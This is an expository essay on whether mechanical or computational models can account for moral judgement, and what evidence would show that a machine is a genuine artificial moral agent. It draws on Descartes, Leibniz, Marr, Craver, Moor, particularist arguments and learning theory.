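# Mechanical Explanations of Moral Judgement and the Evidence for Artificial Moral Agents

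## What is doubted and what a proof of concept is

A mechanical explanation of moral judgement breaks down how someone tells right from wrong into steps a machine could carry out. Psychologists and philosophers look for such explanations to understand people. Engineers look for them because they build machines that act with less and less supervision, and they want to prevent those machines from hurting anyone. Sceptics of both projects accept that a computer may play chess or land an aircraft, but they say that knowing it is wrong to walk past an injured child is a different sort of task, and that no arrangement of steps will amount to it.

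In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Franklin and Allen described how LIDA, a computer model of human thinking in general, might work through a moral dilemma. They ended by conceding that many people "will remain suspicious of mechanical explanations of moral faculties", and answered that the proof would be in the pudding.

They did not claim to have built a working moral agent. LIDA had no theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, and they thought it would need something like one to handle social situations. They had ideas for adding one, but such extensions would at first be "only theories with no proof of concept". They wrote that no computer system of the time could make sophisticated moral decisions, and that the few experimental programs with some sensitivity to moral considerations were rudimentary.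 Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* similarly describes the young field as mostly philosophical reflection, with a few experiments.

The proverb leaves open what would count as proof. Wallach and colleagues ended with several questions whose answers depend on this. They asked whether the steps they describe match the way people decide, whether the steps are good enough for practical purposes if they don't, and whether the agent would need felt experience. A robot that behaved impeccably for a year would largely settle the practical question but provide almost no evidence about felt experience.

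### The terms, in one everyday case

Suppose a woman has promised to meet her brother's train at six. At ten to six she comes across a stranger who has fallen on the pavement and cannot get up. Nobody else is around. Should she break her promise and help him?

Most people would quickly say yes, but the answer draws on several capacities. She has to notice that the man is hurt and not just sitting down. She has to remember her promise and have some idea how her lateness will affect her brother, who might wait twenty minutes in the cold or miss a hospital appointment. She then has to weigh helping the man against keeping her promise. If she stays, she may feel guilty, and the guilt may prompt her to ring her brother and apologise. Each of these capacities is a *moral faculty*, meaning one that a person uses to tell right from wrong or to act on that judgement.

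The phrase need not mean a special organ of conscience, even if its old-fashioned sound suggests one. Wallach and colleagues argued that many moral decisions use the same mental processes as other decisions, though they allowed that some might need additional ones. If noticing the man's pain is ordinary noticing applied to something morally important, then an account of perception and memory already explains much of moral judgement. But if moral judgement has some ingredient of its own, such accounts could all succeed and still leave it out.

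A *mechanical* (or computational) *model* of a faculty describes it as steps that a machine could carry out to turn inputs into outputs. In a crude model of the weighing, let *h* be the harm to the stranger if the woman walks on, *c* the loss to her brother if she does not turn up, and *m* an extra weight for having promised. The model returns "stay" whenever *h* > *c* + *m*. With *h* at 8, *c* at 2 and *m* at 1, it returns "stay", which is the expected *verdict* (the answer or choice that a person or system gives in a particular case).

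The model is appealing because nothing in it is mysterious. But it doesn't explain where the 8 and the 2 come from, and arriving at those numbers was the hard part. It also has no room for a third option, such as calling an ambulance, waiting until it comes and sending her brother a message. A serious model would have to explain how she sees that the option exists. It would not have to consist of explicit rules, as this one does. "Mechanical" in this sense covers anything a machine could run, including a network that has learned its behaviour from examples and contains no rule that anybody wrote.

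Now put a delivery robot in the woman's place, with a parcel due at six. If the man's injury bears on the robot's choice to stop, the robot is an *artificial moral agent*, or AMA: an artificial system that takes moral considerations into account in choosing what to do. If it stops only because he is blocking the pavement, it is not. The definition asks for less than the name suggests. It does not require that the robot feel anything, or that anyone could fairly blame it. Wallach and colleagues were similarly modest about the agent they had in mind, which was to take in as much ethically relevant information as it could in the time available for choosing an action. (The initials are ambiguous in recent work. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, write about "Artificial Moral Advisors", systems that people consult.)

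### What a proof of concept proves

A *proof of concept* shows that a design can do something at all, without showing that it does so reliably or everywhere. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds. That was enough to show that a machine heavier than air could take off under its own power with a man on board, but not that it was ready to carry passengers.

Researchers in many fields offer demonstrations of this kind, but Elliott, in *Proof of Concept Research*, describes the criteria for judging them as still poorly specified. Malaterre and Nghe (2026), in *The logic of proof-of-concept research*, give the most useful analysis here. They distinguish three properties in any such project. The first defines the class of objects under study, the second is the one researchers want and set out to demonstrate, and the third is one they promise in the background. For the robot,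 the class might be machines built to a certain design, the demonstrated property might be stopping for an injured stranger in a trial, and the promised property would be behaving decently on real streets, in situations no one had rehearsed.

Malaterre and Nghe point out that the step from the demonstrated property to the promised one is not deductively valid. It rests on assumptions about how probable it is that objects with the first two properties also have the third. For flight, these assumptions were fairly good, because lift works much the same on the hundredth metre as on the tenth. They are harder to defend in the moral case. Perhaps everybody who lay on the ground during the robot's trials needed help, and the robot cannot tell an injured man from a sunbather. Then its success, though real, will not carry over to places where people also lie down to sunbathe.

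One success refutes the claim that no machine could do the task, whereas a failure refutes only the claim that this machine, built this way, could do it. A string of failed robots therefore shows only that the problem is hard, which few people deny. But a success counts against the doubter only if the machine succeeded at the right task. If the concept to be proved were merely that an artefact can give the usual answer to the promise case, a card with "help him" printed on it would prove it.

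### The older doubts

René Descartes anticipated this difficulty in *A Discourse on Method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked like human beings and copied human actions as closely as was practicable, and he thought two tests would expose them. First, they might cry out when touched, but they could never arrange words to reply to whatever a person said, as even the dullest human being can. Second, however well they did some things, they would fail at others, which would show that they acted from the arrangement of their parts and not from knowledge. He argued that reason is a "universal instrument", of use on any occasion, whereas a mechanical part needs a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could in practice hold enough parts for everything that happens in a life. Descartes was writing about reason in general, but moral life is a good place to look for the failures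 he predicted. For example, the man on the pavement may turn out to be an actor at work or a thief's accomplice.

Descartes's argument depends on how many parts a machine would need, and he overestimated the number because a computer reuses the same parts for different tasks. Language models now pass his language test, but his other test has held up better. He noted that a clock tells the time more accurately than people can, yet nobody takes this as a sign of a mind. On his view, outstanding results on one sort of task are not evidence of reason, and a system that also fails oddly at other tasks invites suspicion.

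Leibniz's doubt is more fundamental, because it does not depend on the machine's failing at anything. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, he imagined a machine that thought, felt and perceived, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine. A visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see only cells acting on other cells. Leibniz could accept that, because he did not think that the brain's parts explained perception either. Anyone who thinks they do has to say that the visitor missed the explanation because it lies in how the parts are organised, which a person can fail to see even when standing among them.

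### Performance and competence

Descartes's contrast between acting from knowledge and acting from the arrangement of one's parts has a successor in current research. The philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, and he worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a 2026 paper in *Nature* about testing for the difference. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, defines *moral performance* as producing morally appropriate outputs and *moral competence* as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, so performance alone does not establish why an output was appropriate.

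Two delivery robots may both stop for the fallen man. One stops for any large object at ground level. The other gives stopping a higher priority when it detects signs of injury, and a higher one still when there are no other helpers. They perform equally well in this case, so an observer who saw nothing else could not tell which was competent.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken by itself, that definition might count the robot that stops for large objects as morally competent, provided that the large objects it met were always ones it should stop for. May's definition excludes that robot, so it is closer to what the doubter wants to know.

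Even the stricter definition does not mention consciousness, so a demonstration of competence would bear on Descartes's doubt but not on Leibniz's. Human beings do not always meet the definition themselves. Leibniz compared people who act from habit to physicians who practise without a theory, and he reckoned that people act this way in three-quarters of what they do. The woman who stops for the stranger may have stopped because her mother always did. It would be odd to require a machine to reason, in every case, in a way that decent people manage only some of the time.

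### Why language models change the problem

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have made these distinctions urgent. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, which are random at the start of training. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. BYU-Idaho's *How Large Language Models Are Trained* puts the number of repetitions in the billions. For large models, the text can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, websites and scientific papers, according to Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*. The resulting model can be difficult to use and may produce harmful text, so developers train it further. *How Developers Steer Language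 Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two common methods. One is more training on examples of the desired output. The other is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that fit a written set of principles.

No one builds a part for noticing harm or weighing promises at any point in this process. If a model has such capacities, it acquired them while being trained to predict text and please raters. In 2010, Wallach and colleagues had a mechanical model but no agent that could show it working. A language model that proved competent would, by contrast, show that some mechanism can make competent moral judgements, but its developers would be unable to say how.

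The old question can now be tested in a way it could not be before. A researcher can describe the fallen stranger in ordinary English, ask what the woman should do, and try a thousand variations within a day. Earlier programs could handle only the few kinds of case that their builders had encoded by hand.

But the same training makes the obvious tests unreliable. Promises that conflict with rescues are a stock example in moral philosophy, so a model trained on most of what people have written about morality has seen the case many times, along with the answer and commentary on it. A correct verdict with an elegant justification may therefore be recall. UT Austin's *How models are made*, a set of teaching slides, states the general rule that a benchmark is useful until its answers leak into the training data. May makes the same complaint about moral tests, according to UAB Reporter, and adds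 that models are good at guessing which answer their questioners want to hear. Reinforcement learning from human preferences would tend to produce that skill. So a test that asks people whether they like a model's moral advice measures something close to what the developers trained the model to achieve.

### Two questions

One question still open in the literature is whether any mechanism could make moral judgements at all. *Limitations of Computational Morality* finds limits in every approach to building moral machines, from explicit rules to neural networks, and argues that trying to understand human ethics computationally is misguided unless the attempt rests on an analysis of the main moral concepts. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, observe that scholars still dispute the criteria of moral intelligence, including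 whether being human is one of them. If being human is a criterion, no machine will ever qualify, but that would settle only how to use the phrase "moral intelligence" and leave open whether the robot can tell that the man is hurt.

The other question is what observation would show that a given mechanism can make moral judgements. It needs a separate answer, because someone can believe that moral machines are possible and still be fooled by a bad demonstration of one. How far an observation can settle a doubt also depends on whose doubt it is. Descartes predicted that the machine would fail in some of the situations that arise in life, and trials can count for or against that prediction. Leibniz had already granted the machine everything a trial could reveal, so only an argument can answer him.

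## Deciding which claim a demonstration is meant to support

Suppose the company behind the delivery robot films fifty trials in which somebody lies injured on the pavement, and the robot stops every time. A viewer could take the film to support any of four claims, and could easily move from one to the next without noticing.

The *verdict claim* is that the robot gives acceptable verdicts in cases of this kind. The *explanation claim* is that it reaches them as people do, so its design helps explain human judgement. The *competence claim* is that it has moral competence in Joshua May's sense, by some mechanism which may differ from the one people use. The *agency claim* is that it is a full moral agent, which others can fairly hold responsible for what it does.

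A robot that stops for any large object could satisfy the verdict claim in all fifty trials, and it would explain nothing about people.

The explanation claim can likewise hold for something that makes no moral judgements. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), describe a model of how people judge an unfamiliar action by imagining that everyone did it. The model counts the people who want to do the action and are in a position to, estimates what would happen if they all did, and converts the result into a degree of acceptability. If people do follow these steps, a spreadsheet that ran them would help to explain human judgement. But it would not be telling right from wrong, because a researcher would have noticed everything that mattered and typed it in.

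Children can have moral competence without full agency. A four-year-old who runs for help because her friend is bleeding has responded to the right thing for the right reason, yet nobody holds her responsible as they would an adult. The claims also cannot be ranked so that each includes those below it, since many adults are full moral agents but give appalling verdicts.

Which claim matters depends on what the demonstration is for. In his exchange with Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy asked that a machine pick the most appropriate option, "for whatever reason", but did not require it to feel the regret that a good person feels about a duty left undone. Allen replied that even if full moral agency were the wrong goal, he would need a detailed case about the risks before giving up on a more limited one. Dancy also wanted the machine to respond appropriately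 to new situations, so for his purpose even the verdict claim has to hold beyond the filmed trials.

### Three levels of explanation

The explanation claim is that two systems work "in the same way", a phrase that needs a more precise meaning. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book, uses a supermarket cash register as an example.

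The top level is the task, which covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition, so any device that meets them is adding.

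The second level, below the task, consists of the algorithm, or the steps for doing the task, and a way of representing the inputs and outputs. The register might use Arabic numerals and add the digits from right to left, carrying when needed. Roman numerals could represent the same sums but would need different steps. The lowest level is the physical realisation. A child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, but in a brain instead of wires.

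For the woman who finds the injured stranger, the task is to work out from the facts what she ought to do. Her algorithm might weigh the harm against the promise, or it might find the most similar case she remembers and copy the answer. Either algorithm could return "stay", and either could run on neurons or on a chip. So two systems can match at the level of the task but differ in both algorithm and hardware.

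But the comparison with the cash register is limited, because nobody has a list of conditions that defines the right moral answer as the shoppers' conditions define addition. Awad and colleagues propose consistency as one requirement: cases that share the same relevant features should get similar decisions. This is reasonable but not sufficient, since a robot that never stopped for anyone would also meet it. Whoever marks the test must still decide which features are relevant and what they call for, so even the verdict claim rests on that person's moral judgement.

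### How it could work and how it does

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, separates models that merely reproduce a behaviour from models that explain it. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that could produce the behaviour if organised in a certain way, while a *how-actually* model describes the parts that do produce it. *How-plausibly* models lie between the two and fit what researchers already know about the parts. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver gives the example of a slide rule. It multiplies well, but most people do not multiply by sliding one logarithmic scale along another.

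Marr and Craver both mention a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays noughts and crosses using an algorithm that cannot lose. As Craver says, nobody thinks the machine's blueprint explains how human beings play. But its existence would disprove the claim that no mechanism can play the game.

The same reasoning applies to a moral machine that works differently from people. The competence claim requires only that some mechanism can do the job, and a working machine shows that one can. The explanation claim is about which mechanism operates in people, and theirs might be different. The machine's success is still slightly relevant to people, because it removes one reason for believing that they must have some non-mechanical faculty, namely that no mechanism could do what they do. That leaves the machine as a how-possibly model of human judgement.

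Anything that makes the moves in noughts and crosses is playing the game, because the game consists of its moves. But sceptics about moral machines deny that moral judgement consists of its verdicts, so they don't accept a run of good verdicts alone as a working example of machine moral judgement.

When several algorithms give the same answers, Marr advised looking at failures to find out which one people use, since different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given too little information. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain did not use it, and that a second algorithm, from 1979, was roughly right. Their theory of the task was the same both times. Psychologists also learn about hidden steps from how long a task takes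 under different conditions, and from which tasks interfere with each other, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. For moral judgement, agreement between a model and people on easy cases is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. It would be stronger evidence if the model made the same mistakes that people make when they are hurried.

Craver also warns that words such as "process" and "represent" can fill a gap in a model without explaining anything. LIDA, the model of human thinking from which Wallach, Franklin and Allen hoped to build a moral agent, has a gap of this sort. It uses small programs called attention codelets, each of which detects one kind of information. Wallach and colleagues wrote that moral deliberation would need codelets "sensitive to morally relevant information", which nobody had yet designed. Craver does not object to a gap when researchers admit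 it, as they did. But noticing what is morally relevant is a large part of what the doubter wants explained.

*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* argues that an explanation need not identify working parts, because some models of how people recognise and categorise objects explain these abilities without being mechanistic. If so, psychologists might explain moral judgement without saying which parts of the brain do what. Their account would still have to be true of people, which is why a slide rule is a poor theory of mental multiplication even though it can multiply.

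### Kinds of moral agent

Two classifications from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines, help to show which claim a demonstration is meant to support. The better known is by the philosopher James Moor. His weakest category, the *ethical impact agent*, covers anything whose actions have ethical consequences. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality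 (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents, which act *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it. This is close to the competence claim. He had been more cautious in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), where he allowed that an explicit agent might only "act as if it had" general principles, a description that an imitator could also meet. He also allowed that the line between implicit and explicit agents might sometimes be a matter of degree. His preferred test was to ask the robot to justify its decisions, and he thought persuasive justifications would establish its competence in that area. That was sensible when no machine could discuss a dilemma, but language models have since been trained on a great many justifications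 and may produce persuasive ones by imitation.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sort machines along two scales: autonomy, or what the machine has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, or how much morally relevant information it can take in. A profile of Wallach in Yale Scientific puts a hammer at the bottom of both. A machine has *operational morality* when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and built in the responses. The profile's example is a robot carer whose patient refuses to take his medicine, a difficulty its designers could predict. Once they can no longer predict how the machine will behave, it needs *functional morality*, which Wallach describes in *The Conscience Of The Machine* as processing an array of moral considerations in choosing what to do. *Full moral agency* is at the far end of both scales.

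This scheme suggests asking, for any demonstration, whether the designers had thought of the case beforehand. If they had, the moral thinking may have been theirs, and the demonstration shows operational morality at most. The question is harder to answer for language models. Their developers cannot foresee what users will type, so the models work in conditions that call for functional morality, but this is not evidence that they have it.

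Some philosophers reject the middle of both classifications. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* allows that there could be moral machines but holds that they would have to be full moral agents, not just things that model moral behaviour. On this view, the competence claim is true only if the agency claim is. A buyer would not learn from this what makes the robot stop, though it may be the right way to use the word "agent". Moor's categories have lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses their value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

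### One programme with two aims

Awad and colleagues want to do for ethics what Marr did for vision. Their programme aims to help engineers build ethical AI systems and to describe human moral judgement in computational terms. They expect work on each goal to help the other, and it often may. But the two goals have different standards of success. When people judge badly, an accurate description has to include their errors, which an ethical AI system should avoid.

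In their example of matching donated kidneys to patients, an algorithm can maximise the number of transplants and still have to choose between several ways of reaching that number, each of which saves different people. It might break the tie in favour of patients in better general health. This seemingly reasonable rule works against poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. An engineer would treat this as a fault and correct it. But if most people break ties by health, a psychologist modelling their judgements has to keep the rule, because correcting it would make the model less accurate.

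Driverless cars have already produced a conflict of this kind. A German commission set up in 2016 ruled that cars must not use the ages of potential victims to decide whom to save, but research on public opinion found that people would typically spare the young over the old. A program that ignored age would comply with the commission's rule but fail to match typical public opinion. Anyone who reports that a system "matches human moral judgement" or "behaves ethically" has chosen one of these standards, and a decision that is correct by one can be an error by the other.

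Awad and colleagues propose bringing the two together through a version of *reflective equilibrium*, in which one compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure until they agree. This method is old and respected in moral philosophy, but each time a principle overrules what people actually think, the resulting system describes them less accurately.

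### Explaining a judgement and justifying it

Even a complete how-actually model of human moral judgement would not show that the judgements were correct. Wallach, writing in Philosophy Now, recalls David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is", which some philosophers take to mean that nobody can learn what is right from how people make decisions. Quartz's *The push to create AI-friendly ethics codes is stripping all nuance* makes the same complaint about a study that examined how hundreds of people evaluated moral scenarios, but not whether they were right. People once widely accepted slavery, and a historian with enough evidence could correctly explain why a particular slaveholder thought it permissible without showing that it was.

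Arithmetic works the same way. A psychologist might trace each step that leads one child to answer 12 when adding 7 and 5, and another to answer 13. Both accounts would be equally causal, but a reader who did not know the sum could not tell from them which child was right.

A good reply is that the causes of a decision still bear on how much to trust it. Awad and colleagues imagine training an algorithm on hospitals' past decisions about who should get scarce intensive care, to reveal factors missing from the official guidelines. Suppose one factor is the patient's chance of survival and another is the patient's accent. Learning that accent swayed a decision is a reason to trust it less, even though it may have been right by luck, while learning that it followed the chance of survival is a reason to trust it more. But both conclusions assume that survival matters here and accent does not.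 The algorithm cannot supply that assumption, and Awad and colleagues leave it to ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, to decide which factors are sound and which are biases.

Learning that a judgement has a mechanical cause should reduce trust in it only if that cause has nothing to do with what makes the judgement right or wrong.

### How far a pass should move an observer

Once an observer has settled on a claim, there remains the matter of how much a particular test should change her mind. Take the competence claim, and let *p* be the probability she gives it before the test. Let *a* be the proportion of competent systems that pass, and *b* the proportion of imitators that pass. By Bayes's theorem, the probability after a pass should be

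*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

In this invented example, the observer starts with a 20% estimate that the system is competent, and competent systems pass 95% of the time while imitators pass 80% of the time. Out of 100 systems like this one, she expects 20 to be competent, of which 19 pass, and 80 to be imitators, of which 64 pass. Competent systems account for 19 of the 83 passes, so a pass should raise her estimate to about 23%. She learns almost nothing from a pass because most imitators pass too.

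Now suppose she uses a better test, which 90% of competent systems pass but only 10% of imitators do. She expects 18 passes from the competent systems and 8 from the imitators, so a pass raises her estimate to about 69%. A failure lowers it to about 3%, since only 2 of the 74 systems that fail are competent. This test is far more informative than the other one because imitators pass it much less often, while competent systems pass it only slightly less often.

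She may not be able to make up for a weak test by repeating it. Thirteen passes on the weak test would shift her belief slightly more than one pass on the strong test if the passes were independent of one another, given the kind of system being tested. But an imitator that has memorised the stock answer to promise cases will pass all thirteen for the same reason it passed the first, so the fifty filmed trials may be little better evidence than one.

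The pass rates to compare also depend on the claim. If competent systems are equally likely to pass whether or not they work like people, then a pass is no evidence about whether a competent system works the way people do.

Nobody knows the true rates, because nobody has a set of machines already known to be competent. Researchers can roughly estimate *a* by giving the test to thoughtful adults, and *b* by giving it to imitators they build themselves, such as a program that only looks up published answers. The estimate of *b* is likely to be too low, since the system under test may be a better imitator than any they thought to build.

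## Whether judgement that resists rules can still be computed

By Bayes's theorem, an observer who starts by giving the competence claim a probability of zero will still give it zero after any number of passed tests. Some philosophers think this starting probability should be about zero. They argue that computers follow rules and that nobody can turn good moral judgement into rules.

John McDowell made the best-known case for the second half of that argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He thought it implausible that anyone could codify a reasonably adult moral outlook. However subtle the code, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Philosophers call this thesis *uncodifiability*, meaning that no finite set of stated principles yields the right verdict in every case.

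Suppose the woman on her way to the station has a rule to break a promise whenever a stranger needs urgent help. The rule works until the day she is carrying her brother's insulin. She can add an exception for promises on which somebody's health depends, but then the stranger may be bleeding heavily while her brother has a spare dose at home. Each fix is easy once she sees that the rule goes wrong, but seeing this takes the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

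Jonathan Dancy holds a more radical view, *particularism*. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021) summarises it as the view that there are no general moral principles, and that being a moral person is not a matter of having them. Dancy's main argument is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. The pleasure an outing will give people is usually a reason to arrange it, but if the outing is to a public hanging, their pleasure makes it worse. So even the principle that pleasure always counts in favour of an act is false, and a model that adds up fixed weights will sometimes give a feature's weight the wrong sign.

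Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar position by thinking about skill. Beginners at chess or driving follow rules they can recite, while experts see what to do and often can't explain how. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to work from a discrete list of instructions and no such list could reproduce this tacit knowledge.

### The argument against machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser put these views to work in a 2015 paper against autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on their paper, sets out the argument in three lines. Applied to machines in general, it runs:

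1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues wrote that, if they are right, their claims "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality", so their objection goes beyond the crudeness of existing weapons. They argue separately that a machine could not act for the right reasons. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because of the restrictions of their coding.

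Purves and colleagues focus mainly on the second premise, which has support well beyond particularism. John Stuart Mill believed in a single supreme moral principle, but he wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Other philosophers point out that applying any principle takes judgement. Someone who knows that cruelty is wrong still has to recognise that a particular joke is cruel. A further rule for recognising cruel jokes wouldn't remove the need for judgement, because she would also have to recognise when that rule applied.

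They treat the first premise as nearly obvious, and it is the weaker one. The argument is valid only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both premises. But people who say that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules might be making any of three claims:

- *No principles:* no list of principles that people could state and grasp gives the right verdict in every case.
- *No algorithm:* no program of any kind gives the right verdicts.
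- *No learning:* no system could acquire the ability from examples.

McDowell and Dancy argue for the no-principles claim. The case against machines needs one of the other two, and neither follows from it.

Running a trained neural network means following an algorithm in the strictest sense. It consists of multiplying and adding numbers in a fixed order, which a person with enough time and paper could do by hand. Yet none of those numbers is a statement of a principle. Networks can tell cats from dogs in photographs, though nobody has written down principles that separate the two in every photograph. So we can't conclude that no program could have an ability just because people can't state the principles behind it.

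A defender of the argument might answer that the network's numbers are a code, since they are finite and determine every output. In that sense of "code", the first premise is true. But McDowell's reasons then no longer support the second premise, because they concern rules that people write down and check against their own sense of the case. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who has built neural networks that classify moral cases, calls a standard *surveyable* if its length and complexity are restricted. Even if no surveyable standard captures morality, which is plausible, a machine does not need one.

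Taken literally, the no-algorithm claim is also too strong. There are finitely many descriptions of a moral case that fit into a hundred English words. If each description settles the right verdict, then a table pairing descriptions with verdicts exists mathematically, and looking up a verdict in it is an algorithm. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, the table would have up to 10^400 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build it. The remaining question is whether a program of manageable size could give the same verdicts and whether anyone could find it, which brings the dispute back to Descartes's worry that a machine could never hold enough parts.

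### Learning from cases

Machine learning is the obvious way to look for such a program. *Should we stop killer robots?* criticises Purves and colleagues for ignoring this approach and the more distant possibility of emulating a human brain on a computer. In *Moral Mechanisms*, Davenport (2014) separates a learning robot into its hardware, its learning mechanism, and the rules that result from its encounters with the world. Engineers design the hardware and the learning mechanism, but they may never have seen the rules. Dreyfus's objection to lists of instructions may be fair against rules that programmers write by hand, but it has much less force against instructions for learning.

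Dancy himself suggested that neural networks could help to explain how people classify situations without principles. In 2006, Guarini tested the idea on cases of killing and letting die. Each input was a short coded description of who did what to whom, with a motive or a consequence, such as one person killing another in self-defence or letting him die for money. Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which processes a description one part at a time and keeps a trace of the earlier parts. He trained it on cases he had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, without supplying any principle, and it then classified most of the new cases plausibly.

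This counts against the no-learning claim, but only in a tiny domain. Guarini had decided in advance which features a case could have, and the new cases recombined features from the old ones. He could not have tested the network on the insulin case, because it had no input for insulin.

Guarini did not think the result vindicated particularism, because moral thinking involves revising verdicts as well as sorting cases. People can revise verdicts by finding two cases that differ in a single feature but received different verdicts, and asking whether that feature justifies the difference. Anyone who answers relies on something more general than either case. Guarini later examined how a trained network grouped cases internally and found that he could describe the grouping with *contributory* standards, under which a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. He concluded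 that particularists had some legitimate insights but may have underestimated such principles.

Who is right about the network makes little difference to the argument against machines. If the network has no principles, a machine can classify moral cases without any. If it has contributory principles that nobody gave it, a machine can learn principles from examples.

*Generalists*, who believe that moral principles exist, would expect the second result. They reply to Dancy that the true principles are complicated. Pleasure, for example, counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone else's suffering, and there may be twenty further conditions. Generalists can also point out that children learn morality from a limited number of examples and then agree about many new cases, which would be surprising if the examples had no pattern.

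Learning theory gives an idea of how much complexity a learner could cope with. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, sets out a standard result about a learner choosing from a finite set of candidate rules. Let |*H*| be the number of candidates, *ε* the proportion of new cases the learner may get wrong, and *δ* the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. Then it is enough to have

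*n* = (1/*ε*) ln(|*H*|/*δ*)

labelled examples. Imagine that the true moral rule is 100,000 binary digits long, about the length of a 2,000-word essay stored as plain text. There are then roughly 2^100,000 candidates. For an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1.4 million examples, and a rule twice as long would need only about twice as many. So a moral code could be far too complicated for anyone to survey and still be learnable from a realistic number of cases.

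The formula assumes that the right rule is among the candidates and that the labels are correct. It also leaves out the time needed to find a rule that fits the examples, which can be enormous. But a particularist will object most to the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Particularists worry about unusual cases, in which a familiar feature counts the opposite way, and a learner that is right on 95% of ordinary cases can still fail on all of these.

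Every learner also needs assumptions about what it is learning. Stenseke gives the example of a forecaster who predicts sun or rain on each of three days. Averaged over the eight possible sequences of weather, any forecasting method is right half the time. It beats chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and the method favours those. Similarly, a learner that treated every conceivable morality as equally likely would learn nothing from its examples about the next case. Stenseke quotes Karl Popper's remark that the builders of a learning machine must decide beforehand what it will treat as similar. A machine that learns morality therefore gets some of its moral assumptions from its design or its data.

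Graff (2024) makes the particularist's worry more specific in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*. He argues that people can learn from moral examples because they share a "form of life", roughly the needs, reactions and practices that make the same things strike them as alike. A child scolded for pulling the cat's tail also stops pulling its ears, because she knows what it is to be hurt. Graff therefore thinks artificial agents are unlikely to reach full moral competence, though they may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less.

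Graff may be right about what people need, but a machine may not need the same thing. Language models train on an immense written record of this form of life, including its quarrels, apologies and advice columns. Whether that record is a good enough substitute for living it is an empirical question. One test that follows from Graff's argument is to give a machine cases that people find easy but that no one has written about. If the machine handled them well, that would be hard to explain on his view. Failures would support his view, though less so if people also disagreed about the cases.

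### Noticing what is relevant

A system that has learned to weigh the insulin correctly can't apply that learning unless it also identifies the insulin as relevant. The difficulty of picking out what matters from everything that might is one version of the *frame problem*. The name comes from a narrower puzzle in logic about how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

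In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has this information but fails to work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and starts a proof about how much the wheels will turn, but the bomb explodes before it finishes. They teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while it sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore.

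Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons brought the problem into ethics in 2009. They argued that it counts against both the view that the mind applies programmable rules to stored representations and the view that exceptionless principles could fully systematise morality. In their view, morality can still be objective without such a system.

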